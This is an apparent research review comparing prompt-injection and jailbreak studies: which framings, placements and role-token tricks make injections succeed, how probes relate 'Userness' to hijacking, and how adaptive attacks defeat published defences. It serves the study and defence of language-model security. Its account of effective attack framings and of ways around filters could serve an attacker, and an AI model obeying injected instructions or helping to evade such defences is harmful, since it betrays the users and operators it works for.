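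Old templates can still work on newer models. In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026) used the combined attack from 2023 as a baseline against GPT-5.4 mini, with simple defences in the prompt. It succeeded 47% of the time on Agent Security Bench and 38% on their own new benchmark, with each figure coming from a single run. The 47% is probably too high, because Agent Security Bench's code makes the attacker's tool available at every stage of the task and repeats the injection in almost every tool result. The 38% is more informative, because the injection appears only once in the new benchmark and the system prompt warns the agent about malicious instructions.

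### No framing is best everywhere

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,232 questions to test four injection templates on six models that choose an answer from a list or give a score, rather than on chat agents. "No template dominates," the researchers report. When they placed the injection in the material the model had to judge, simply repeating the attacker's preferred answer was the best template on a model called Bosun, producing that answer 32% of the time. On OpenJEV it was the worst, at 6%, while a request to double-check the answer reached 47%. When the researchers put the injection in the task instructions instead, which would require a more privileged attacker, a direct order became the best template on OpenJEV.

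The familiar demand to ignore earlier instructions is just as unpredictable. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested how often models followed commands hidden in invisible characters, with and without that demand. Adding it lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% on Anthropic's Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% on GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% on Anthropic's Sonnet. The researchers suggest that training has taught some models to resist this kind of language. If so, adding a well-known trick to a plain command can make the attack a weaker baseline.

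Claims of authority have a mixed record. AgentDojo's false system label did little better than a plain command on any model in the table above. But in *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that a longer message impersonating someone in charge worked well. They tested it on long documents, alongside the five older designs they had compared in 2023. When GPT-4o was summarising email threads and the attacker wanted it to include a link, the plain command succeeded 1% of the time, the combined attack 3% and the claim of authority 69%.

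The impersonation may not fully explain the attack's success. In the paper-review task, for example, the message also praises the paper, lists awards and warns that any other score would break the rules, while the plain command does none of this. A fair test of authority would put the same praise and warnings in both messages and change only the supposed sender. The longer message still works on newer models. Averaged over four tasks, it succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, compared with 8% without an attack. Liu and colleagues don't report the plain command's success rate on that model, so the framing's effect there is unknown.

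*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested 20 scenarios, changing only the framing within each and keeping the attacker's target and the required action the same. On GPT-4o mini, a neutral command succeeded in 5 of 20 trials, a claim of authority in 12, and a message giving the agent a new role in 15. With no injection, the target action never occurred.

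Rashidi reports that no comparison between framings was statistically significant, but tested each framing only against the claim of authority. Fisher's exact test, which Rashidi also used, gives a p-value of about 0.004 for 15 successes against 5. That is still below 0.05 after multiplying by six to allow for every pair of the study's four framings. The new role therefore probably helped, though 20 trials are too few to estimate by how much.

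*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that explicit injections succeeded far more often than subtle ones, whereas Rahman and Kim's results favored inconspicuous injections. The paper tested five wordings inside four text structures, all intended to make an agent store planted text in its long-term memory. On GPT-5.4, explicit requests to save the text and urgent commands each succeeded 97.5% of the time, while the subtlest wordings succeeded between 2.5% and 8.3% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more resistant but showed the same order, from 24.2% for the explicit request down to zero for the subtle ones. Saving things is an ordinary job for an agent with a memory, so an explicit request to do it may not have looked out of place, as a request to send a secret to a stranger would.

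### Where the text sits

The position of an injected command can also change its success rate. Liu and colleagues placed their authority message at the front, middle or end of long documents, and separately tried four visual layouts for each type of document. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 documents per task.

| Task | Front | Middle | End | Range over four layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
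| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% | 70–81% |
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% | 75–87% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that position is critical and layout is not. Most of the support comes from code review, where moving the message from the front to the end raised the success rate by 34 percentage points, while the layouts differed by only 12. In email summaries, position changed the rate by 9 points and layout by 11, and with 100 documents neither difference is easy to distinguish from chance. In the other two tasks, the attack succeeded almost every time, so neither position nor layout could change the result much, and a weaker attack would have given a better test.

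*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) also found that instructions hidden at the bottom of papers Gemini 3 Flash was reviewing worked much better than instructions at the top, a quarter of the way down or in the middle. Wording had an even larger effect than position. If one attack is at the start of a document and another is at the end, a difference in their success rates can't be attributed to framing alone.

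For an agent that uses several tools, position can also mean the order in which it reads their results. Rashidi put the same authority message in the result of the first, second or third tool call, and success fell from 60% to 20% to 10%. Most of the decline happened because agents finished their work before they reached the message. Of the 20 agents in each condition, 18 reached the message in the first result, seven in the second and seven in the third. The attack succeeded against 12, four and two of those agents, respectively. The success rate among agents that reached the message may also have declined, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

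### When a plain command scores zero

A plain command is worth including in any injection test. If it succeeds more often than the benign control, the agent has a basic weakness that even a careless attacker could exploit. Without the control, a plain command can appear to work when it has no effect. In Liu and colleagues' code-review task, GPT-4o approved 27% of code changes both after a plain command to approve them and with no attack.

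The plain command is also a baseline for framed attacks, as long as the tester puts both in the same position and tries several wordings of each.

A score of zero on a plain command is much less informative than a success, because the agent may never have read the command. Rashidi also tested a fifth position, past the point the agent had to reach to complete its task, and recorded 0 successes in 20 trials, but only one of the 20 agents reached that position.

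An injected instruction can also fail because the agent is unable to carry it out. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. Hofer and colleagues point out that AgentDojo can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails even then, an attack success rate of zero doesn't show that it resisted the injection.

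An agent may also ask for clarification before it acts. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept doing this when Chen and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo, which is designed for agents that act at once. Asking first may protect users very well, but an agent can ask without recognising the injection, and asking may not help if the user approves requests without reading them.

Small samples also make the success rates uncertain. When no injection succeeds in 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval still reaches 16%. None of the ten overt injections succeeded against GPT-4o in 200 trials, so its interval reaches only 1.9%. But those trials repeated ten kinds of attack, and the interval applies only to those ten, not to the many others an attacker could write. Published benchmarks also cover a limited range of attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) identify nine ways in which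 injections differ, and find that most of the nine benchmarks they examined cover only a small part of that variation.

GPT-4o never leaked the secret in response to the plain command. This result is easier to interpret than most zeros because Rahman and Kim also tested framings that worked. The same agent, with the same secret and tools, leaked every time it read certain other pages. Since it could clearly read the attacker's text and carry out the theft, the zero reflects how it responded to the plain command. That result doesn't show the secret was safe, because other framings still extracted it.

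## Why do some attack designs succeed where others fail?

Judging errors explain some of the reported gaps between attacks, but they don't explain why GPT-4o leaked a secret after reading some web pages and not others. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some about how developers train models and others about what happens inside a model as it processes an attack.

### Gaps left by training

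*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the first systematic account of why some attacks succeed. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the paper proposes two ways the refusal training can fail.

One reason some attacks succeed is that they give the model *competing objectives*. The attacker adds an instruction that looks harmless but is hard to follow while refusing. If the model follows it, the reply starts out compliant, and training on ordinary text makes the model more likely to continue that way. A request without such an instruction doesn't create this conflict, so it should fail in some cases where a request with one succeeds.

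The other is *mismatched generalization*. A model learns language from a huge, varied collection of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller one, so it may understand a request in an unusual form, such as an encoding, that the refusal training never covered. If so, a plain English request should be the easiest to refuse, and an unusual form should work only on models that can understand it.

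Wei and colleagues tested 30 designs, including the unmodified request, on 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 answered one of the unmodified requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. For two of the attacks, the researchers also wrote a version with the same form but without the part meant to create the conflict. With GPT-4, an instruction to open the reply agreeably succeeded on 22% of requests, compared with 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting. A list of rules against typical refusal language succeeded on 25%, and the reversed rules succeeded on none. The first difference, seven successes against two, could be due to chance, but the second is unlikely to be.

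The results for encoded requests matched what mismatched generalization predicts. One encoding succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 but only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand the text. A popular character template showed the opposite pattern, succeeding on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. Whether a more capable model is more vulnerable can therefore depend on the attack design.

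*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the same idea by combining techniques that a model resists one at a time. A combination may succeed only because each technique adds another chance of success, so its success is weaker evidence than it looks. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, three techniques succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests separately and 56% together. With three independent attempts at those rates, at least one would succeed on about 61% of requests (1 − 0.78 × 0.75 × 0.66).

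Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their confirmation of the two ideas as indirect. The ideas are also so flexible that either could explain why a role-play template succeeds. The template's detailed instructions may compete with refusal, and its fictional setting may lie outside the refusal training. Neither idea can be used to predict which of two templates will work better.

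### Memorised attacks

Refusal training covers some framed attacks, but a model may learn to refuse only those that resemble its training examples. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent could resist a command hidden in a web page. It could recognize that the text came from a web page and is therefore not an instruction, however it is worded. Or it could match the command to a known attack, which would work only for familiar attacks.

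If models refuse attacks by recognising ones they have memorised, well-known templates should fail and new ones should often succeed. The models should also refuse harmless text that looks like an attack. Some evidence supports all three predictions. Claude v1.3 refused every request inside the character template that succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4, including a harmless control request. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other designs worked on Claude. Llama 3.1 likewise resisted a famous template but not Chowdhury and colleagues' new ones. Testing models like these with an old template therefore understates the risk.

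Developers who train a model specifically to resist injections can run into the same problem. According to *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), the attacks in many training sets follow narrow patterns, such as coming late in the prompt, containing certain strings or covering only a few topics. A model can then learn to reject any prompt that fits the pattern, even a harmless one. Similarly, Ye and colleagues point out that an agent that has learned to distrust every request to upload a file will also distrust such requests from the user.

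Memorisation explains why attacks fail much better than it explains why they succeed. Novelty alone doesn't make an attack succeed, since all 13 new framings that Rahman and Kim wrote failed on GPT-4o. Ye and colleagues inferred that successful resistance must come from memory partly because they found that models track the source of text poorly. They did not examine what the models had seen in training. An agent might also ignore a command because it looks unrelated to the task, as GPT-4o seemed to do even without a confidentiality policy.

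### Who seems to be speaking

Ye and colleagues' main explanation is *role confusion*. They argue that a model identifies the speaker more from how the text sounds than from its role label. On this account, a plain command on a web page fails when it reads like part of the page, and framing helps to the extent that it makes the command read like something the user would write.

Testing this requires measuring which role a model assigns to a piece of text. As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which it updates layer by layer. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property from those numbers. Training one on ordinary conversations wouldn't help, because user messages differ from tool output in both role label and style, and the probe could learn to detect either.

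Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text and placed each one under five labels: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and tool output. This gave 1,250 sequences per model. The words were identical under all five labels, so the probe could tell them apart only by the label's effect on the hidden states. (The researchers left out the hidden states of the label tokens themselves.) For a token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe estimates the probability of each role. The probability of the user role is the token's *Userness*:

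Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

They then ran the probes on 200 real conversations with each of four open models. User messages with the correct label had an average Userness of 84% to 99.7%, depending on the model. When they relabelled the same messages as tool output, Userness was still 76% to 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. Although the probes had learned only to detect labels, they responded mostly to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model represents text labelled as the user's and text that sounds like the user's in much the same way.

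The next experiment tested whether this measurement predicts hijacking. The researchers wrote one command telling an agent to send out a file of simulated credentials and placed it, unchanged, inside 212 templates. Of these, 73 stated in plain words where the text came from, 42 borrowed message formats from other models, 67 were small variations on such formats, and 30 were controls that gave no indication of a source. Each of 1,000 attempts used a randomly chosen template and one of ten Wikipedia articles, which the agent had to summarise. The researchers averaged Userness over the command but not the template, so they always measured the same words.

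Success rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% of attempts in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the 212 templates but all of the top 5% by Userness. Merely stating a source could therefore change how the model represented the command.

Perhaps such templates are just better attacks, and Userness adds nothing. Ye and colleagues checked this with a regression that includes the declared role. With p as the probability of success, it gives

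log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 × U − 0.64 × T

where U is 1 if the template attributes the text to the user, T is 1 if it attributes the text to a tool, and both are otherwise 0. Among templates with the same declared role, ten more percentage points of Userness multiply the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8. Userness therefore predicts success beyond what the declared role does.

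In a separate experiment, attacks succeeded far more often when their text imitated a model's own reasoning. Rewording the same argument in ordinary prose removed most of the effect.

The evidence covers a narrow range of models. Ye and colleagues probed only four, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and all 1,000 attempts used the smallest, gpt-oss-20b. That model was also the most vulnerable to ordinary injections in their other agent test. The leading commercial models may represent roles differently, and outsiders can't probe them without access to their hidden states.

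Besides its style, the way injected text is tokenized can give it authority. Models normally mark roles with reserved tokens. If someone types the characters of such a marker into a web page, the application's software may turn them into the reserved token or into ordinary text tokens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on identical injections. The reserved tokens made the attack much more successful on three of four open model families, but made only a small difference on the fourth.

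The token results show that the same characters can carry different authority depending on how they are encoded. For a tester, this means that the same injection can be two different attacks when two applications encode it differently. It also means that Ye and colleagues go too far when they write that, to a model, "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one." Their account of role confusion could still hold for style, since a forged marker and a user-like tone may both make text seem to come from the user.

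### Does the role signal cause the hijacking?

Ye and colleagues changed the template around the command, and a template could affect both Userness and the attack's success without one causing the other. For example, a template that makes the web page seem to have ended might raise both. To show that the role signal causes the hijacking, researchers need to change the signal inside the model while keeping the text the same.

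In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on pairs of prompts in which the same command was either something the user wanted done or material to summarise. They subtracted the average hidden state for the second kind of prompt from the average for the first to get a "role direction". They measured how well a model's hidden states separated the two kinds using AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing.

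A probe identified the role with an AUROC of about 0.92 on both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, even when the researchers reversed the link between roles and quotation marks after training the probe. A classifier that saw only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.51. The role direction also predicted behaviour in AgentDojo, where it separated 96 hijacked runs from 96 in which the agent resisted (AUROC 0.835 at the best layer).

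However, changing the hidden states along that direction had almost no effect on attacks in AgentDojo's workplace chat. The researchers then estimated a second direction from earlier runs by comparing hijacked agents with agents that had resisted. Changing the hidden states along this second direction reduced the attacks' success rate.

| Edit to the hidden states | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
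| None | 34.6% | 32.5% |
| Along the role direction | About the same | 31.6% |
| Along the direction from earlier hijackings | 21.2% | 19.5% |

So a role signal can predict hijacking without being an effective place to intervene. This doesn't refute the role confusion explanation, because Yu and colleagues used a different role measure and smaller models than Ye and colleagues. Role information elsewhere in the model may also have remained after Yu and colleagues' edits. In a simpler test on Qwen, editing along the role direction did cut attack success from 46% to 26%.

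The role direction may carry information about more than roles. In another test, the researchers took two ordinary user requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. Both were real instructions, so role alone shouldn't have distinguished them. But when they replaced the part of one request's hidden state along the role direction with the same part from the other, the model switched tools in up to 98% of cases.

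Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adapted role probe on two newer models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. Their version measures how much injected text resembles a system message. They compared it with a measure of how far the model's attention moves away from the user's task, and with a detector trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones. The table shows each method's AUROC for separating injections from 1,000 harmless prompts.

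| Measure | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention shift | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Injection detector | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The role probe picked out successful attacks better than failed ones, as role confusion predicts, though the difference on Gemma was small. Attention shift picked out successful attacks even better. The injection detector did best on failed attacks, perhaps because a blatant injection is easy both to recognise and to resist. Recognising an injection therefore seems to be different from being influenced by it.

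These comparisons are still correlations, and the set of attacks wasn't a natural sample. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with versions strengthened by adding a claim of authority. These versions made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma. A measure of resemblance to a system message could score well partly because of these added claims.

### Recognising harm without refusing

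Role confusion explains less about role-play jailbreaks, since the user writes the whole message and doesn't need to pretend that any of it came from someone else. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for a different failure in their study of role-play templates, in which the model detects that a request is harmful but doesn't refuse.

For each harmful request they wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. The difference between the average hidden states for the two sets served as a rough harm signal. They measured it over the words of the request and again at the tokens that mark the start of the model's answer. If r is the signal without role-play and δ is the signal with it, the share that survives is approximately

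ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

A score of 1 means the signal is as strong along its original direction as it was without role-play, and 0 means none of the signal remains along that direction.

On three of the four models, the researchers could compare requests for which role-play overturned a refusal with requests that the model still refused. In the later layers, with AdvBench requests, the score for overturned refusals was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 at the start of the answer for requests that the model still refused. The models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the role-play, but little of that distinction carried over to the start of the answer.

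A role-play template may work even with the harmful request in full view because the framing weakens the harm signal before it reaches the start of the answer. A plain request fails because the signal does reach that point. *HARC* (2026) reports that the internal directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in certain layers, with the same structure in five model families. Something similar can happen with injections. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which Qwen3 8B encountered an injection and a probe detected it. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

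Chowdhury and colleagues also tested for cause by adding the missing part of the signal back at the start of the answer, with the prompt unchanged. This restored refusal in up to 100% of cases, but the experiment was exploratory because they designed and tested the edit on the same requests. In a later experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, they used held-out requests and replaced the outputs of three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, with those from the same prompt without its fictional scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points, and replacing the outputs of random groups of heads didn't produce the same reduction.

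This is stronger causal evidence than any yet available for Userness, but it doesn't show that role-play succeeds because the harm signal is weakened. Some edits also made the models refuse harmless requests. One type, designed to undo the scenario's effect, raised these refusals by 33.5 percentage points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. An edit that makes a model refuse nearly everything will reduce harmful answers whether or not it repairs the link that role-play weakened. Chowdhury and colleagues claim only that the components they edited influence refusal.

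### One weakness or several?

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested whether all jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. If they did, a developer could fix it once, and a tester could learn a lot from any strong attack. The researchers tried 10,800 jailbreak attempts, built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, on five open models. They then trained probes to predict from the hidden state at the end of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed.

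On attack methods they had been trained on, the probes were right at least 70% of the time for every model and over 80% for three of them, where guessing would give 50%. Kirch and colleagues then trained new probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out a different one each time. On the omitted method, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes transferred better on Ministral 8B, a model without safety fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt.

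This would help explain why no framing is best in every setting, and it predicts that a model's resistance to one design is weak evidence of its resistance to another. Chowdhury and colleagues found something similar within a single template. Its fictional scenario and response instructions had their largest measured effects through different parts of Llama 3.1 8B.

However, the probes may have failed to carry over to new methods because success rates varied so much between methods. On Ministral, the median method had a success rate of 26% and the best exceeded 90%. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well just by recognising which method produced the prompt, which wouldn't help with a method it hadn't been trained on. In that case, its failure wouldn't show that the new method works differently.

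Kirch and colleagues showed that the features their probes used to predict jailbreak success affect models' behaviour. Shifting a model's hidden states towards those features made it comply with more harmful requests, and shifting them the other way made it refuse more. But they ran this test on plain requests, without jailbreaks, so it doesn't show that jailbreaks work through those features.

### Which explanations are rivals?

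Many of these explanations can be true at once. Competing objectives and mismatched generalization describe how training leaves a model vulnerable, while role confusion and the weakened harm signal describe what happens inside the model during an attack. Roughly as Ye and colleagues see it, training could leave a model prone to role confusion, and its developers could then hide the problem by teaching it to refuse well-known injections.

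Some of these explanations also account for different attacks from others. The tomato page's request for the word "teapot" is harmless, so a weakened harm signal can't explain why it works. A role-play template can succeed even when the model isn't confused about who wrote it.

An injection may fail because the model has memorised the attack or because it recognises that the text didn't come from the user. To separate these explanations, a tester could try each of two commands both in the user's message and on a web page. The first would be new, harmless and relevant to the task, since a model may ignore anything irrelevant. The second would be a legitimate request that resembles a well-known attack, such as a user asking the agent to upload one of their own files.

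| Command | Where it appears | A model that recognises the source | A model that relies on memorised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and harmless | User's message | Obeys | Obeys |
| New and harmless | Web page | Ignores it | Obeys |
| Resembles a known attack | User's message | Obeys | Refuses |
| Resembles a known attack | Web page | Ignores it | Refuses or ignores it |

The two models differ only in the middle two rows. An ordinary injection test covers only the last row, where both seem safe.

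For jailbreaks, Chowdhury and colleagues' harm signal could help separate Wei and colleagues' two explanations, a conflict between objectives and a gap in training coverage. If the signal disappeared when a request was encoded, the model probably failed to detect the harm, which would point to a gap in coverage. If the signal survived, either explanation could hold. The model might have detected the harm but another objective overrode refusal, or it might never have learned to refuse in that setting. The strong signal inside role-play templates therefore doesn't decide between the two explanations.

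Researchers could also test whether different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. They could take an edit to the model's internals that restores refusal under role-play and try it against translated requests or optimised suffixes. If the edit also stopped those attacks, without making the model refuse harmless requests, the designs would probably share a mechanism.

The most direct test of role confusion would repeat the 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b with the same text but lower the command's Userness inside the model. If the agent stopped obeying the web page but still obeyed its user, the role signal would be a cause of the hijacking. If the most successful templates still worked about 70% of the time, Userness would only correlate with whatever makes them work.

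## Is a fixed set of known attacks enough to test a defence?

A model that has only memorised known attacks will pass any test made up of them, and so will a filter built from the same collection, so passing doesn't show that either would stop other attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025, USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections, adjusting their methods to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adjusted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

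### Why the attacker has the advantage

The argument for adaptive testing rests on three premises. Attackers can find out how a defence works, because researchers publish their methods and anyone can download an open model. They can revise a failed attack, for example by rewording a malicious email and sending it again. And they need to succeed only once to steal a company's files, even if it takes fifty tries.

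If all three premises hold, a defence is only as strong as its result against the best attack that someone can find for it. A static set may not contain that attack. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, express this as an inequality. Let C be all the classes of attack, and let R_c(f) be how well a model f survives the best attacker who uses only class c. A test that covers only some classes, S, measures the left side of

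min over c in S of R_c(f) ≥ min over c in C of R_c(f)

Leaving a class of attack out of a test can make a model look safer than it is against an attacker who can use any class, but never less safe. Damianakis and Psounis sort prompt injections into six classes and report that the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of them.

Not every attacker is patient and well informed. Whoever wrote the tomato page can't see how the assistant summarises it and may know nothing about the assistant's defences. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that real attackers rarely know the system they are targeting and that each failed attempt could expose them. A test that assumes a patient, well-informed attacker will overstate the danger from attackers without those advantages.

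*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". A *defence-adaptive* attacker knows how the defence works, while an *iterative-adaptive* attacker revises the attack after seeing its results. An attacker can be one without being the other, so two tests described as adaptive may assume quite different attackers.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences. Three change the prompt, three retrain the model, four filter text and two rely on a hidden check. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their options were optimisation like GCG's, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and human testers.

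The tests of most of the injection defences used 80 cases from AgentDojo. The static attack in this table is AgentDojo's "important instructions" message. The adaptive attack is the rewriting search, with up to 800 queries per case.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (markers in the prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
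| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The researchers measured the static figures themselves by running one message on models they chose, so the figures don't match the near-zero rates that the defences' creators first reported.

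On GPT-5 Mini, the static message never succeeded even with no defence, so its zero success rates can't be used to judge the defences. The adaptive search succeeded in at least 47% of cases against every defence.

The adaptive attack's success rates also vary more than the headline figure of "above 90%" suggests. Nasr and colleagues write that the defences based on prompting gave no improvement over the undefended model. That is roughly true on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. The search ran only once per case and its results varied a lot between runs, so the size of this benefit is uncertain. PIGuard lowered the success rate on both models, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

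The static test also made retraining look more effective than it was. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist template injections. The static message succeeded 35% of the time on the original Llama and 5% of the time on Meta SecAlign, but the adaptive search succeeded 100% and 96% of the time, respectively. The training did raise the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

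The other four defences did no better. Automated attacks succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt, and on 100% against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. They also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden check, they got the model to do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

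As a group, human testers did better still. More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and the automated search also attempted 29 of the contest's scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of these, while at least one person succeeded on every one. This compares many people with a single run of a program. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

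### Did revising help, or just retrying?

The static attack in the table is one fixed message, whereas the search could try up to 800. Some of the gap may therefore come from the extra tries, which raise the chance that at least one succeeds even if the attacks themselves are no better.

The test in which CAISI raised the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81% largely avoids this problem. The team measured its attacks on held-back tasks, so it could not keep revising an attack until the attack worked on a particular test case. The attacks were written for AgentDojo's office tasks but also worked in its banking, travel and workplace-chat environments.

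In a separate test of retrying, CAISI attempted each of its five injected tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to almost 100%. Some cases must therefore have been much harder than others, and retrying alone did little to raise the success rate on those.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of tailoring an attack to a defence. They tested eight defences on 100 InjecAgent cases with an agent built on Vicuna 7B, and six of the eight also with an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. With no defence, plain commands succeeded in 56% of cases on Vicuna and 9% on Llama.

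They also tested two of the defences with machine-optimised attacks that didn't take the defence into account. One flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other rewrites incoming text before the agent reads it.

| Defence | Agent | Optimised, ignoring the defence | Optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | Vicuna 7B | 24% | 76% |
| Improbable-text filter | Llama 8B | 22% | 61% |
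| Rewriting | Vicuna 7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewriting | Llama 8B | 8% | 54% |

The attacks in both columns use machine-optimised text, so most of the difference probably comes from tailoring the attack to the defence. Running GCG does not by itself make a test adaptive. A team that ran it without accounting for the rewriting defence would have reported 8% on Llama instead of 54%.

However, these attackers had the advantage of seeing the full prompts and the weights of both the agent and the filters. Both models are small and old. Zhan and colleagues also did not test defences in combination or measure how much each defence interfered with ordinary work.

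Knowing how the defence works also helped the attack in one of Nasr and colleagues' tests. Their search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without information about the defence, and 95% of the time when they supplied the MELON paper's description and code.

A newer benchmark, *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026), gives less clear evidence about revising attacks. It had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios for up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw each response and could change its approach, while the defending model started afresh each round. Success rates were between 0% and 1% in the first round, and between 8.3% and 19.0% over all 15.

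Much of this result could come from retrying the attack rather than revising it. An attack with a 1% chance of success in each of 15 independent rounds will succeed at least once 14% of the time. To measure what the attacker gained from feedback, the researchers would need a comparison in which it made 15 attempts without seeing any responses. Whatever the cause, these models would have appeared almost perfectly safe in a test limited to first attempts.

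In a true multi-turn attack, the model remembers the conversation, so the attacker can build up to a request gradually. The title of a 2024 study of such jailbreaks by Nathaniel Li and colleagues describes defences as "not robust to multi-turn human jailbreaks yet". Rando and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people could still find stronger attacks than automated methods could. Testing with a fixed set of single messages can't reveal this weakness.

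### A quarter of a million attempts

A public competition lets many people with different ideas attack the same models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by the security company Gray Swan. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. They succeeded 8,648 times, with at least one success against every model. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and hide it from the user in its reply.

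Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were much higher when counted by scenario. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The rules favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked companies to switch off separate filters. But each attack was limited to a single turn. Effort was also uneven, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes.

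CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions particularly for models that already resist known static attacks. CAISI helped with the analysis and received data from the competition.

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI receive all of that data. Each participating company receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. Everyone else gets the testing software and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, but failed on every closed model. Outsiders can ask the organisers to run the full benchmark for them.

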